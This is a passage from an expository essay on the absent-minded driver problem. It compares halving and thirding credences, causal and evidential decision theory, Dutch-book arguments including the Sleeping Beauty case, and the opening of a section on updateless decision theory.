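The replacement program gives the driver control over his later behaviour, which he lacks in the original story, so he needs a new plan. He does better by typing N at random a quarter of the time than by always typing Y. This raises his expected payoff before the trip from 4/3 to 1.375, because he will sometimes use 2/3 at the first intersection and 1/3 at the second. A driver who follows this plan expects 5/3 at an intersection whichever key he presses, so again he has no reason to depart from it.

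### A use in bargaining

Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, applies the match between plan and action to negotiations with a deadline. In each round a proposer offers either the deal she prefers or the deal the respondent prefers. The respondent can accept or refuse, and both get nothing if they reach the deadline without agreeing. A respondent who knows that the last round has come will accept anything, so with perfect recall the proposer gets her preferred deal immediately. Wittbrodt's respondent cannot tell the rounds apart. As in Aumann, Hart and Perry's analysis, he chooses his best response to the present offer while taking his own behaviour in other rounds as fixed.

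Wittbrodt proves that this leads to the same equilibria as a game in which the respondent commits beforehand to one probability of accepting the proposer's preferred deal. Here the equivalence holds in both directions. We can therefore find the respondent's best rule by maximising a single expected payoff, without first working out how likely he thinks each round is.

When both sides are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which they may not agree immediately. If the proposer values her preferred deal at 3 and the other at 2, the respondent accepts her preferred deal with probability 2/3, and talks go beyond the first round a third of the time. She insists on her preferred deal until the last round, when she sometimes offers the other because he might still refuse hers. Other equilibria lead to immediate agreement, so absent-mindedness makes delay possible but not inevitable.

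Wittbrodt thinks such a negotiator need not have a bad memory. A bargaining committee may know the date but work under a standing mandate that lists the offers it may accept, with no exception for the final day. If the other side knows about the mandate, a last-minute ultimatum is less effective.

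## How likely should the driver think it is that he is at the first intersection?

Piccione and Rubinstein disagreed with Aumann, Hart and Perry about what the driver controls, but both sides gave him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first intersection. That figure comes from one of two rules for setting this credence, α. Piccione and Rubinstein thought the other rule was also reasonable and had no firm view about which was right.

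### Counting visits and counting trips

Suppose the driver makes the trip nine times and continues with probability 2/3 at each intersection. On average, he ends up in the disastrous area three times, gets home twice and reaches the motel four times. He passes through one intersection on each of the three bad trips and two on each of the other six, which makes fifteen visits, nine of them to the first intersection.

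*Thirding* gives every visit equal weight, so the driver's credence that he is at the first exit is 9/15, or 3/5. This rule gives the formula α = 1/(1 + q).

Under *halving*, the driver assigns each complete history the probability it had in the bar, then divides that probability equally among the visits in it. The histories that end in the disastrous area have total probability 1/3, all of which goes to the first exit. Those that reach the second exit have total probability 2/3, half of which goes to each exit. His credence that he is at the first exit is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and in general α = (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2.

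| Probability of continuing, q | α by thirding | α by halving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Halving and thirding give the same credence if the driver is sure to leave or sure to continue, because then he knows how many intersections he meets on each trip. Otherwise halving gives a higher credence to being at the first intersection, though never by more than about nine percentage points. The two rules differ more on how the trip will end. Twelve of the fifteen visits belong to trips that end safely, at home or at the motel. Under thirding, the driver's credence in a safe ending therefore rises from 2/3 in the bar to 4/5 at an intersection, while under halving it stays at 2/3.

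The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, an early version of which appears in Piccione and Rubinstein's paper. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Thirders, such as the philosopher Adam Elga, answer 1/3 because they think she should give the three possible awakenings equal credence. Halfers, such as David Lewis, answer 1/2 because the coin is fair and they think she has learned nothing about how it landed.

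### A credence that depends on the choice

Beauty can work out her credence on Sunday because a coin toss determines how often she wakes. As Milano and Perea note, she makes no decision that affects this, whereas the driver reaches the second exit only if he continues at the first. Both formulas for α contain q, so he needs to know how he behaves at intersections before he can calculate the probability that he is at the first.

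In most decisions, a person can settle her beliefs before she chooses, as when she checks the chance of rain before deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking the umbrella won't change that chance. The driver needs α to choose, but he can't settle it first. He reasons the same way at both exits, so whatever he decides now is his best evidence about what he did at any earlier exit, and α depends on what he did there.

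Piccione and Rubinstein's driver holds α fixed while he compares rules, and Aumann, Hart and Perry's looks for an expectation of himself that he has no reason to depart from. The driver could instead let α change with every rule he considers. If he supposes that he uses p at both exits, then α = 1/(1 + p), and since V(p) = p(4 − 3p), his expected payoff at an intersection is

[V(p) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = 2V(p)/(1 + p).

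This expected payoff reaches its maximum of 1.67 at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, while the original plan gives 1.6. Calculated before the trip, though, p = 0.53 has an expected payoff of only 1.28, compared with 1.33 for the original plan.

The formula favours a lower p because it divides by 1 + p, the expected number of visits per trip. In a hundred trips under the plan, the driver earns about 133 and makes about 167 visits. If he continues with probability 0.53, he earns about 128 and makes about 153 visits. His average per visit rises because he makes fewer visits, but his total earnings fall.

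### Why the trip seems worth more on the road

Grove and Halpern were puzzled that the value of the same plan seems to rise from 4/3 in the bar to 8/5 at an intersection, even though the driver was certain to reach one. Lipman explained the difference with Gilboa's two agents, while Grove and Halpern attributed it to the way one counts.

According to Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to critics, Grove and Halpern list every pair consisting of a complete history and a visit within it. The driver has five such pairs, and the two rules weight them differently. With q = 2/3, the weights are as follows.

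| How the trip ends, and where he is now | Payoff | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area, at the first exit | 0 | 3/15 | 3/9 |
| Home, at the first exit | 4 | 2/15 | 1/9 |
| Home, at the second exit | 4 | 2/15 | 1/9 |
| Motel, at the first exit | 1 | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Motel, at the second exit | 1 | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Expected payoff | | 8/5 | 4/3 |

Under halving, each ending keeps the probability it had in the bar, so the expected payoff stays at 4/3. Under thirding, each pair starts with the full probability of its history, so the better trips count twice. The driver then scales the weights to add up to 1.

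In *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, Grove and Halpern (1997) conclude that the expected value of a game from the middle of play is not well defined for an absent-minded player without further assumptions. Under some reasonable assumptions, they find no inconsistency. Other assumptions support Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, but they think these also make it no longer seem paradoxical.

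A thirder has to be careful with the figure of 8/5, or 1.6, because it is a poor guide to what the whole trip is worth to the driver. Suppose that at each intersection someone offers him a sure payoff of 1.5 to give up the trip. If he expects to refuse such offers, he compares 1.5 with 1.6 and refuses. He then averages 4/3, although he could have had 1.5 by accepting at the first intersection.

The forgetful passenger has no control over the car, yet his chance of reaching the end of the road also rises, from 1/4 at the start to 1/3 at an intersection. Aumann and colleagues check the second figure by calculating the fair price of a lottery ticket that pays $100 if he reaches the end. If he buys one at every intersection, he buys 1.5 tickets and collects $50 per trip on average, so the fair price is $33.33, which is what the ticket is worth to someone who thinks he has a 1/3 chance of winning.

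At the start, the passenger knows that the car will reach the first intersection next. Once he arrives there, he can't rule out being at a later one. Aumann and colleagues give a second example, in which the passenger is forgetful but not absent-minded. His probability of reaching a particular destination is 1/3 at the start, and he can be sure that it will later become 1/2.

### Does the paradox need thirding?

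Piccione and Rubinstein thought the driver's problem was just as paradoxical under halving. Schwarz (2008) argued in a draft, *The Absentminded Driver: no paradox for halfers*, that halving removes the paradox. They reach opposite conclusions because Piccione and Rubinstein change only α, whereas Schwarz also changes a second number.

If the driver puts α = 2/3 into Piccione and Rubinstein's formula, he values the plan at 14/9, or about 1.56, which is still more than the 4/3 he expected in the bar. The formula assumes that if he is at the first exit, he will continue with probability 2/3. Schwarz points out that a halfer cannot assume this. Half of his 2/3 credence in being at the first exit belongs to trips that end there, and half to trips that go on. So conditional on being at the first exit, he should give continuing a probability of only 1/2. In general, if a halfer uses a coin that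 lands "continue" with probability q, he should give that result a probability of q/(2 − q) conditional on being at the first exit.

With this correction, he expects to end up in the disastrous area with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. He expects to get home with probability 2/9, of which 1/9 comes from the case where the first exit is still ahead of him and 1/9 from the case where he is at the second. These are the probabilities he had in the bar. The probabilities also match for any other rule he uses at both exits, so he values every such rule at V(p) on the road and still prefers 2/3.

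However, the correction has an odd consequence if the driver uses a fair coin and sees a sign telling him he is at the first exit. He hasn't tossed the coin yet, but if he applies the formula, he should think it 2/3 likely to land "exit". Schwarz replies that expected payoff depends on the driver's own credence, not the coin's objective chance. Many people would still find it hard to see why he should expect anything but even odds from a fair coin he is about to toss.

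In the draft, Schwarz took this as a reason to be a halfer, but in an unfinished postscript he doubted whether a causal decision theorist could use the solution. In a later blog post, *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, he found that a halfer who takes his choice at the other exit as given may never settle on a coin. In *Lost memories and useless coins* (Schwarz 2015), he no longer presented halving as a solution by itself. He now thought that the solution depends on the decision theory as well as the credence, and that all four combinations of halving or thirding with EDT or CDT give different results.

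### What the driver learns by seeing an exit

Milano and Perea offer two models in which the driver learns something when he reaches an intersection. They reject the assumption, made in most of this literature, that he learns nothing.

Their first model has no coin, and absent-mindedness in it means overlooking an exit. Before the trip, the driver considers four possibilities: he will overlook neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both. If he overlooks an exit, he drives past it whatever he had planned. A plan to continue always takes him to the motel. A plan to leave takes him home if he overlooks only the first exit and to the motel if he overlooks both. Otherwise he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. Planning to leave is therefore better when

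4 × P(overlooks only the first) + P(overlooks both) > 1.

When he sees an exit, he learns that he has not overlooked both. Both plans would have taken him to the motel if he had, so learning this can't change which plan is better, and he makes the same choice on the road as in the bar. His acts also don't affect which of the four possibilities is true, which meets a requirement of Savage's theory. But Milano and Perea acknowledge that they have changed the original story, in which the driver notices every exit and forgets it only afterwards.

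Their second model keeps the original story. They divide the journey into two periods and pair each with the three possible endings, giving six possibilities. In one, the driver left at the first exit and is already on the road into the disastrous area during the second period. He can rule this out when he sees an exit. If the two periods are equally likely for each ending, ordinary Bayesian updating (discarding what he has ruled out and scaling up the rest in proportion) gives α = 1/(1 + p), the thirder's credence.

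Milano and Perea then let the driver choose one p for both exits, with α changing as p changes, and get 0.53. Schwarz had obtained the same number from the same formula in his 2008 draft. He took it as a sign that something had gone wrong with thirding, since the driver would be abandoning his best plan without having learned anything relevant. Milano and Perea accept the number and see no inconsistency in planning 2/3 and then choosing 0.53, because they think the driver has new evidence.

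The model also shows where halving comes from. The driver could move all the probability of the possibility he has ruled out to the first period of the same trip, when he is still at the first exit. Philosophers call this procedure *imaging*. It gives α = 1 − p/2, as halving does, and Milano and Perea note that it restores the answer 2/3.

It is less clear that the driver learns anything when he sees the exit. In the bar he knows he hasn't set out yet, so he has no doubt about whether he is already in the second period. The model gives him a prior probability for each period, which he then updates. Piccione and Rubinstein had suggested a similar construction as one way to justify thirding. Aumann, Hart and Perry obtain the same credences but say no information has arrived. If they are right, the driver needs some other reason to prefer 0.53 to a plan he knows would earn him more.

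### Bets against the halfer

Milano and Perea also argue that a clever bookmaker can exploit every driver except theirs. Piccione and Rubinstein had already made a similar but weaker argument against halving, using their version of Sleeping Beauty. At every awakening, someone offers Beauty a bet that pays her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. If she is a halfer, she expects to gain five cents, so she accepts. But if the coin landed tails, she wakes twice and accepts twice, so she has an even chance of winning $1.10 or losing $2, an average loss of 45 cents. A thirder would refuse the bet. Piccione and Rubinstein call this "a sort of 'money pump'", although Beauty comes out ahead half the time.

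Milano and Perea turn this into a certain loss by adding a bet before the trip. Both bets depend on whether the driver ends up safe (at home or at the motel) or in the disastrous area. They assume that he accepts any bet with a positive expected gain by his credences at the time, and that he is offered the second bet at every exit he reaches. They prove that a bookmaker can choose bets that guarantee the driver a loss in every case except when the odds the driver gives on a safe ending are exactly twice as high at an exit as they were in the bar.

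A driver who follows the plan gives odds of 2 to 1 on a safe ending while he is in the bar. A thirder gives 4 to 1 at an exit, as the theorem requires, but a halfer still gives 2 to 1. These two bets would exploit him:

| | Safe ending | Disastrous area | Halfer's expected gain when he accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet in the bar | +$6 | −$10 | +$0.67 |
| Bet at each exit | −$4 | +$9 | +$0.33 |
| Total for the trip | −$2 | −$1 | |

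The halfer accepts each bet when he gets it. On a safe trip he accepts the second bet twice, so he loses $2, and on any other trip he loses $1.

This result counts against the halfer's odds but does little to support 0.53. The theorem concerns how the driver revises his credences, whatever rule he follows at the exits. Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver continues with probability 2/3 and is also a thirder, so he is just as safe from these bets. Milano and Perea's rule is the only one that both passes their test and is best for deciding whether to exit, but only if one accepts their way of judging which decision is best.

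The halfer also has a defence. He loses because he considers each bet separately. If he recognised that he would accept the same bet at the other exit, he would count a loss of $8 on a safe trip instead of $4, and would refuse. Milano and Perea say he should consider only the present bet, since he has no immediate control over what he does at the other exit. Yet they let him choose a single p for both exits, as though his two choices always changed together. It is hard to see why he should take this link into account when deciding whether to leave the road but ignore it when deciding whether to bet.

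### Doing without the credence

In *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, the forum author dadadarren (2021) proposes that the driver should not have a credence about which exit he is at. Such a credence would be a self-locating probability, meaning a probability about where or when one is, and dadadarren thinks these are invalid. On this view, the driver should just maximise V(p), which doesn't contain α.

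His main example, taken from Aumann, Hart and Perry, is a road with three exits, worth 7, 0 and 22 in that order, and a payoff of 2 for driving past them all. The driver's best plan is to leave at the first exit and collect 7. Continuing with probability 1/2 has an expected payoff of only 6.5 before the trip, but it is also action-optimal, and a thirder who follows it expects 50/7 (about 7.14) at an intersection. Since that is more than 7, the driver seems to have reason to switch to it when he gets there. Aumann, Hart and Perry answer that he can coordinate his choices only in the bar. Dadadarren considers this ad hoc. On their account the driver should always follow the best plan, however high the expected payoff of another rule is on the road, so dadadarren concludes that those payoffs have no meaning.

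A commenter called JBlack replied that they do have a meaning, but the wrong one for this problem, because they measure the average payoff per decision instead of per trip. In an example with a thousand exits, the first pays $100, the second pays nothing, every later one pays $101, and driving past them all pays nothing. A driver who always leaves at the first exit gets $100. If he leaves each exit with probability 2%, he averages $99. But if a lottery assigns a different driver to each decision and each of them receives the final payoff, a driver who has to make a decision expects $100.92 under the 2% rule, because most decisions occur on long trips that pay $101. The 2% rule is therefore better for these drivers, though worse for a single driver who makes the whole trip. In response, dadadarren accepted the probabilities in the lottery version, saying that they come from a random assignment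 and are not self-locating.

Another commenter, Measure, simulated the original problem with a driver who continues with probability 4/9, which dadadarren had wrongly thought maximises the thirder's payoff when α varies with p. As thirding predicts, 9/13 of the decisions were at the first exit. Weighting the average payoff after decisions at each exit by how often those decisions occurred gives about 1.64. The driver earned only about 1.19 per trip, and the weighted average is higher because of the same double counting.

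Measure's result makes it hard to dismiss the credence as meaningless, because the credence correctly predicts a frequency that anyone can count. But the result also supports dadadarren's practical advice, because a driver who wants to earn as much as possible per trip shouldn't maximise an average over decisions. If someone at each exit offers him an even bet that it is the first, and each bet is settled separately, the credence of 1/(1 + q) is the fraction of bets he would win, but he doesn't need it to find his best rule for driving.

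## Which combinations of belief and decision rule lead back to the plan?

To work out his choice on the road without relying on what he decided in the bar, a driver needs a credence about where he is and a view about how his choice here relates to his choice at the other intersection. Under CDT, he considers changing only what he does here and takes the rest of his behaviour as given. Under EDT, he treats his choice as evidence about the rest, so when he considers continuing with probability p, he supposes that he uses p at both intersections. Either theory can be combined with thirding or halving, which gives four ways to decide. Schwarz observed that the four differ. They lead the driver to value his options differently, but two of them bring a driver who can randomise with a coin back to the plan of continuing with probability 2/3.

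### The four cases

Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver combines CDT with thirding. If he expects to continue with probability q at the other intersection, his expected payoff from continuing at this one exceeds his expected payoff from leaving by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The difference is zero only at q = 2/3, so that is the only probability of continuing that he has no reason to depart from.

An evidential halfer lets his credences change with the rule he is considering. Halving leaves each ending with the probability it had in the bar, so his expected payoff is still V(p) = 4p − 3p², and he chooses p = 2/3.

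An evidential thirder is in the same position as Milano and Perea's driver. His expected payoff is 2V(p)/(1 + p), or (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This is highest when p is about 0.53, where 8 − 12p − 6p² = 0.

A causal halfer has a credence of 1 − q/2 that he is at the first exit. Continuing is better than leaving by 4 − 3q if he is right and worse by 3 if he is at the second exit, so on balance it is better by

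(1 − q/2)(4 − 3q) − 3(q/2) = 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q².

This is zero at q = (6.5 − √18.25)/3, or about 0.74. (The other solution is greater than 1.) If he expected to follow the plan, he would value leaving at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he would drive on. This calculation compares the two acts directly and leaves aside how a halfer should predict the result of his own coin, the question that made Schwarz doubt that such a driver could settle on one.

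| Decision theory | Credence | Condition on the rule | Rule | Value before the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thirding | 4 − 6q = 0 | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| EDT | Halving | Maximise 4p − 3p² | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| EDT | Thirding | Maximise (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) | 0.53 | 1.275 |
| CDT | Halving | 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q² = 0 | 0.74 | 1.316 |

The last two drivers lose little of the plan's value, about 4% for the evidential thirder and a little over 1% for the causal halfer. The evidential thirder exits too often and ends up in the disastrous area on 47% of his trips, compared with 33% under the plan. The causal halfer continues too often and ends up at the motel on 55% of his trips, compared with 44% under the plan.

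Piccione and Rubinstein found that continuing with probability 4/9 is time consistent. This rule is not in the table because it mixes evidential and causal reasoning. Their driver applies a new rule to the next intersection too, as an evidential driver would, but he holds his credence fixed, as a causal driver would. The same mixture with halving in place of thirding gives a continuation probability of 1/2, which is also worse than the plan.

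### How often to count the second intersection

The driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability q, so his choices at the two exits should be weighted in the ratio 1 to q. A causal thirder's credences about which exit he is at are in the same ratio.

A causal halfer's credences in being at the first and second exits are in the ratio 1 − q/2 to q/2. Under the plan, this ratio is 2 to 1, when it should be 3 to 2. He gives too little weight to the second exit, where he ought to leave, so he drives on too often.

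An evidential thirder double-counts trips through both intersections. Thirding already gives these trips double weight because the driver chooses twice on them. He then allows for the second choice again by supposing that his present choice settles what he does at both intersections. A trip that ends in the disastrous area includes only one choice, so it gets half the weight it should relative to the others, and leaving looks safer to him than it is.

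A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both return to the plan, and each counts the second visit once. The thirder counts it in his credences, then considers changing one choice at a time. The halfer gives each trip its ordinary probability, and counts the second visit by considering a change to both choices together.

### Why causal choice needs thirding

The success of CDT with thirding follows from the product rule of calculus. Suppose the driver could continue with probability x at the first exit and y at the second. The trip would be worth 4x(1 − y) + xy = x(4 − 3y), and V(p) is this expression with x and y both equal to p. To find the slope of V, the product rule tells us to vary x while holding y fixed, then vary y while holding x fixed, and add the results:

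(4 − 3p) + p × (−3) = 4 − 6p.

Each step changes one choice and holds the other fixed, which is also how a causal driver reasons. The first term is his gain from continuing instead of leaving at the first exit. The second is the loss of 3 from continuing at the second exit, multiplied by the probability p that he gets there. So the weights are 1 and p, and dividing both by 1 + p gives the thirder's credences.

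The argument works for any finite problem in which an agent cannot tell some decision points apart. Before the start, the value of her policy is a sum over complete histories, in which each payoff is multiplied by the probabilities of all the steps that lead to it. Suppose she makes some action slightly more likely throughout one information set. The product rule produces one term for each decision point in the set, equal to the probability of reaching that point times the expected payoff of taking the action there and following the policy afterwards. Under thirding, her credence that she is at a given point is the probability of reaching it divided by the expected number of visits to the whole set. It follows that

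slope of the policy's value towards an action = expected number of visits × causal expected payoff of the action.

The expected number of visits is the same for every action, so the policy's value rises fastest when probability shifts towards the action that a causal thirder prefers.

We can check this for a driver who decides by flipping a fair coin. He visits 1.5 intersections per trip on average. At an intersection, he values continuing at 2 and leaving at 4/3, a difference of 2/3. Multiplying this by 1.5 gives 1, which is the slope 4 − 6q at q = 1/2.

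Piccione and Rubinstein used this reasoning to prove that every optimal strategy passes the test of their modified multiself approach, the same test a causal thirder applies. If an agent could gain by replacing one action with another at her present decision point, moving a small amount of probability from the first action to the second throughout the information set would raise the value of her strategy as judged before the start, so the strategy could not have been optimal.

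Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that a policy is stable under CDT with thirding if and only if it meets the first-order conditions for a maximum, meaning that its value, as assessed before the start, has no upward slope toward any available action. For the driver, the only such policy is 2/3, because V rises until that point and falls after it.

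The condition concerns slopes, so it can miss improvements that begin very gradually. The driver running from a policeman has to continue twice to escape, so she escapes with probability p². At p = 0 the slope of p² is zero, which makes always leaving stable even though any positive p would be better. A causal thirder could therefore keep to always leaving, whereas an evidential halfer would compare all the values of p² and choose p = 1.

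Tewolde and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer with showing that every optimal plan is stable under EDT with halving, and that every policy stable under EDT with halving is also stable under CDT with thirding. Neither statement holds in reverse. An evidential halfer can stay with a suboptimal policy when improving it would require her to change her behaviour at two information sets at once.

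A policy that meets the weaker standard is probably easier to find than the best plan. An agent can look for a policy that is stable under CDT with thirding by repeatedly adjusting her probabilities in whichever direction raises the value. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method for large problems. Tewolde and colleagues show that for many familiar problems, including the driver's, the task of finding an approximately stable policy belongs to a class called CLS. No problem in that class is NP-hard unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

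### A version for updateless decision theory

Taylor (2016) reached one half of this result from a different starting point in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. SIA is the self-indication assumption, which amounts to thirding here. Taylor wanted a better intuition for how a UDT agent acts. By definition, such an agent should find the best policy overall, but the definition gives no direct way to compute one.

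In Taylor's model, the world moves from state to state until it reaches an end state with some payoff. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may be the same in several states, and takes an action. She remembers nothing, so her policy can depend only on her current observation. The driver's problem has this form, with two states that produce the same observation. So does Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, because the copy and the original receive the same observation.

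Taylor compares a policy with one that takes one action slightly more often and another slightly less often after some observation. The change in the policy's value is the sum of the effects in every state where the agent sees that observation, weighted by how often she can expect to be in each. SIA uses the same weights. If CDT with these weights favoured a different action, shifting towards that action would improve the policy, so a policy that UDT selects must already agree with CDT and SIA.

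The reverse fails for the same reason that players with a common goal can settle into a poor equilibrium. Taylor concludes that UDT can be seen as CDT with SIA plus some method for ensuring that the resulting policy is the best one overall. This method is needed because an agent who checks only her present act has no way to choose which stable policy to start from. Taylor did not know how to extend the analysis to problems that do not divide neatly into an agent and an environment, such as one where the agent simulates her own predictor.

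In a comment on the post, Oesterheld worked out the corresponding result for EDT and halving. A halfer divides the probability of each history by the number of times she makes the observation in it. An evidential agent considers changing her action on all of those occasions together, and adding up their contributions cancels the division. Another commenter asked whether splitting up probabilities only to add them back together had any significance. Oesterheld replied that the step was mathematically pointless, but that its purpose was to obtain a version of EDT, which people normally expect to include self-locating beliefs.

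The two successful pairs support the plan in different ways. An evidential halfer arrives at 2/3 by repeating the calculation he made in the bar. He could leave out his credence about where he is and get the same answer. A causal thirder makes a different calculation, which depends on that credence, and finds no reason to depart from the plan. His result is more surprising, but it offers less guidance in problems with several stable policies.

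### Betting arguments for the same two pairs

Briggs (2009) had already matched thirding with CDT and halving with EDT in "Putting a Value on Beauty", a chapter on Sleeping Beauty in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*. The argument uses Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent is willing to accept one at a time but that together guarantee her a loss. Beauty has to know in advance how the betting works, because otherwise the bookmaker would only be exploiting her ignorance.

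The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that costs her $15 if the coin lands heads and pays her $15 if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, the bookmaker offers her a second bet that pays $10 on heads and costs $10 on tails. Every payoff also includes a few cents in her favour. If she accepts the second bet each time, she loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands, because she makes that bet twice if it lands tails.

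Briggs points out that this works only against a halfer who follows CDT. An evidential halfer counts the loss at both awakenings, $20 in all on tails, and refuses. But an evidential thirder loses money on a different pair of bets. On Sunday, she accepts a bet that pays $15 on heads and costs $15 on tails. At each awakening, the bookmaker offers another that costs $20 on heads and pays $5 on tails. She accepts because she gives tails a credence of 2/3 and counts the gain at both awakenings, $10 in all. She again loses about $5 however the coin lands.

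Leaving out the extra cents, Beauty values the two waking bets as follows.

| Beauty's approach | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| EDT with halving | −$5.00 | −$5.00 |
| EDT with thirding | −$10.00 | $0 |
| CDT with halving | $0 | −$7.50 |

The extra cents turn each zero into a small expected gain, so the last two versions of Beauty each accept one of the bets. The first two refuse both, and their valuations differ by a constant factor of 1.5, the average number of awakenings. A causal thirder doubles the probability of tails because there are two awakenings, while an evidential halfer doubles the payoff. The products stay in the same proportion, so the two always accept the same bets. Briggs proves that anyone who bets this way is immune to Dutch books, assuming that she makes the same choice at awakenings she cannot tell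 apart and that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about its outcome.

The second assumption holds for a side bet on how the trip will end, if the driver is already following a fixed rule, but not for the decision to leave or continue, because that decision affects how the trip ends and how many intersections he passes. The argument therefore doesn't cover his choice of p, which requires the argument from slopes instead.

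*A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) also presents a variant in which evidential halfers lose along with evidential thirders, if an act is evidence about decisions made with different but symmetric information.

Briggs gives a second argument, based on accuracy instead of money. Suppose Beauty wants to minimize the expected squared distance between her credence x in heads and the truth. Adding up her errors over all awakenings gives an expected error of ½(1 − x)² + ½ × 2x², which is smallest at x = 1/3. Averaging her errors within each outcome of the coin toss gives ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is smallest at x = 1/2. Briggs thinks a causal decision theorist should use the total, because being wrong at one awakening doesn't cause Beauty to be wrong at another. An evidential decision theorist should use the average, because an error now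 is evidence of the same error at the other awakening.

### Should the driver choose his credence to fit the plan?

The driver could use these results to reason backwards. If he is a causal decision theorist, for example, and knows that 2/3 is the best plan, he could adopt thirding because it lets him keep to that plan. Conitzer describes the general method behind such reasoning in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (*De se* beliefs are beliefs about oneself, including where or when one is.) The method is to turn a puzzle about belief into a decision problem, work out what each candidate belief would lead an agent to do, and ask whether those acts are reasonable. Dutch book arguments are a special case.

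The four-case table shows why this method cannot settle the driver's credence by itself. It tests a credence and a decision theory together, and both thirding and halving pass when paired with the right theory. If a driver chooses badly, either her credence or her decision theory could be at fault. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* (Schwarz 2008) gives a comparison in which a person and her clone each decide whether to open a box. Opening it is better for her whatever the clone does, but if both open their boxes, she can expect to lose $10, and if neither does, she loses nothing. CDT recommends opening the box and EDT recommends leaving it closed, even if she is equally confident under either theory that the clone will act as she does. A loss in this game would be a reason to question how she chooses, but not her credences. A causal halfer could say the same about her losses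 to Hitchcock's bookmaker.

Another, more basic objection is that a credence should reflect a person's evidence, and the usefulness of a belief is not evidence that it is true. If Briggs is right, someone who changes her mind about Newcomb's problem should also change her mind about how Beauty's coin landed, even though she has learned nothing about the coin.

Briggs expects to be accused of confusing practical with theoretical rationality and admits to it, but claims to be "in good company". The standard arguments that credences should obey the laws of probability already rely on practical considerations, such as avoiding a sure loss or having consistent preferences. Arguments from accuracy may be based on the goal of truth, but they still require a view about how to pursue a goal.

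This answer is only partly convincing. An ordinary Dutch book argument puts the same constraint on everyone, whatever their decision theory, and leaves much to be settled by evidence. But in Beauty's case the practical argument fixes her exact credence, which depends on an unresolved dispute between decision theories. Briggs does offer one consideration that doesn't depend on payoffs. Suppose Beauty sees a red paper at one awakening and a blue one at the other, with a die roll deciding the order. The colour is no evidence about the coin or the day. Yet on Briggs's version of halving, her credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 as soon as she sees either colour, while a thirder's stays at 1/3. Briggs counts this as a weak reason to prefer thirding, and with it CDT.

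Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, take the backward reasoning much further. They look for self-locating beliefs that would make CDT agree with the best plan in problems like Newcomb's, where the agent may have no copies at all. In one example, a predictor is right 75% of the time. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads, and on tails simulates her and fills the box if the simulation takes only that box. She might then be the simulation herself. Under thirding she gives this a credence of 1/3, so taking one box gains her

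1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $332,667.

Under CDT, she should now take one box. She makes 1.5 choices per game on average, counting the simulated ones, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000. This equals the difference between the value of one-boxing before the game, $750,000, and that of two-boxing, $251,000, as the argument from slopes predicts.

If the predictor runs simulations, the agent's belief is reasonable. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might adopt it even if he doesn't, because whether she identifies with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. But the required beliefs can become very strange. In another of their examples, a woman named Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, who has to decide twice without remembering the first time. Dorothea thinks her twin's probability of cooperating depends on her own as it would if the twin consulted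 three simulations of Dorothea before each decision and tended to follow the majority. To make CDT fit the best plan, Dorothea gives a credence of 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of the simulations, though nothing in the story suggests that the twin runs any. Cooper and colleagues also describe cases with abrupt dependence between agents in which no reasonable self-locating belief always makes CDT compatible with the plan.

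The driver's credence is better supported because he actually passes through the intersections, and he can count visits without knowing which strategy is best. If he accepts thirding for that reason, he can use Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem without reasoning backwards. As long as he chooses causally, he will have no reason at the intersection to depart from 2/3. A halfer doesn't need to change his credence to keep to 2/3, because he can do so by choosing evidentially.

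## What do timeless, updateless and functional decision theory tell the driver to do?

The causal thirder must work out how likely he is to be at the first exit before he can confirm the plan. Wei Dai thought the driver could skip this step. In a 2009 post, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, he asked why Aumann, Hart and Perry had defined a separate standard, action-optimality, for choices made at an intersection, when the driver could remember the plan he made in the bar, or work it out again, and carry it out. He objected that testing for action-optimality is more complicated than finding the best plan and doesn't always lead to it.

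### A program that calls the driver twice

Dai applied the theory he had proposed a month earlier in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent's decision algorithm, S, looks for every place where the world program calls it with its current input, then picks the best output for all of them.

The driver's trip can be written as a very short program that uses two random strings, i and j, in place of the coin tosses at the two intersections.

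1. Run S on i. If the answer is "exit", the payoff is 0.
2. Otherwise, run S on j. If the answer is "exit", the payoff is 4.
3. Otherwise, the payoff is 1.

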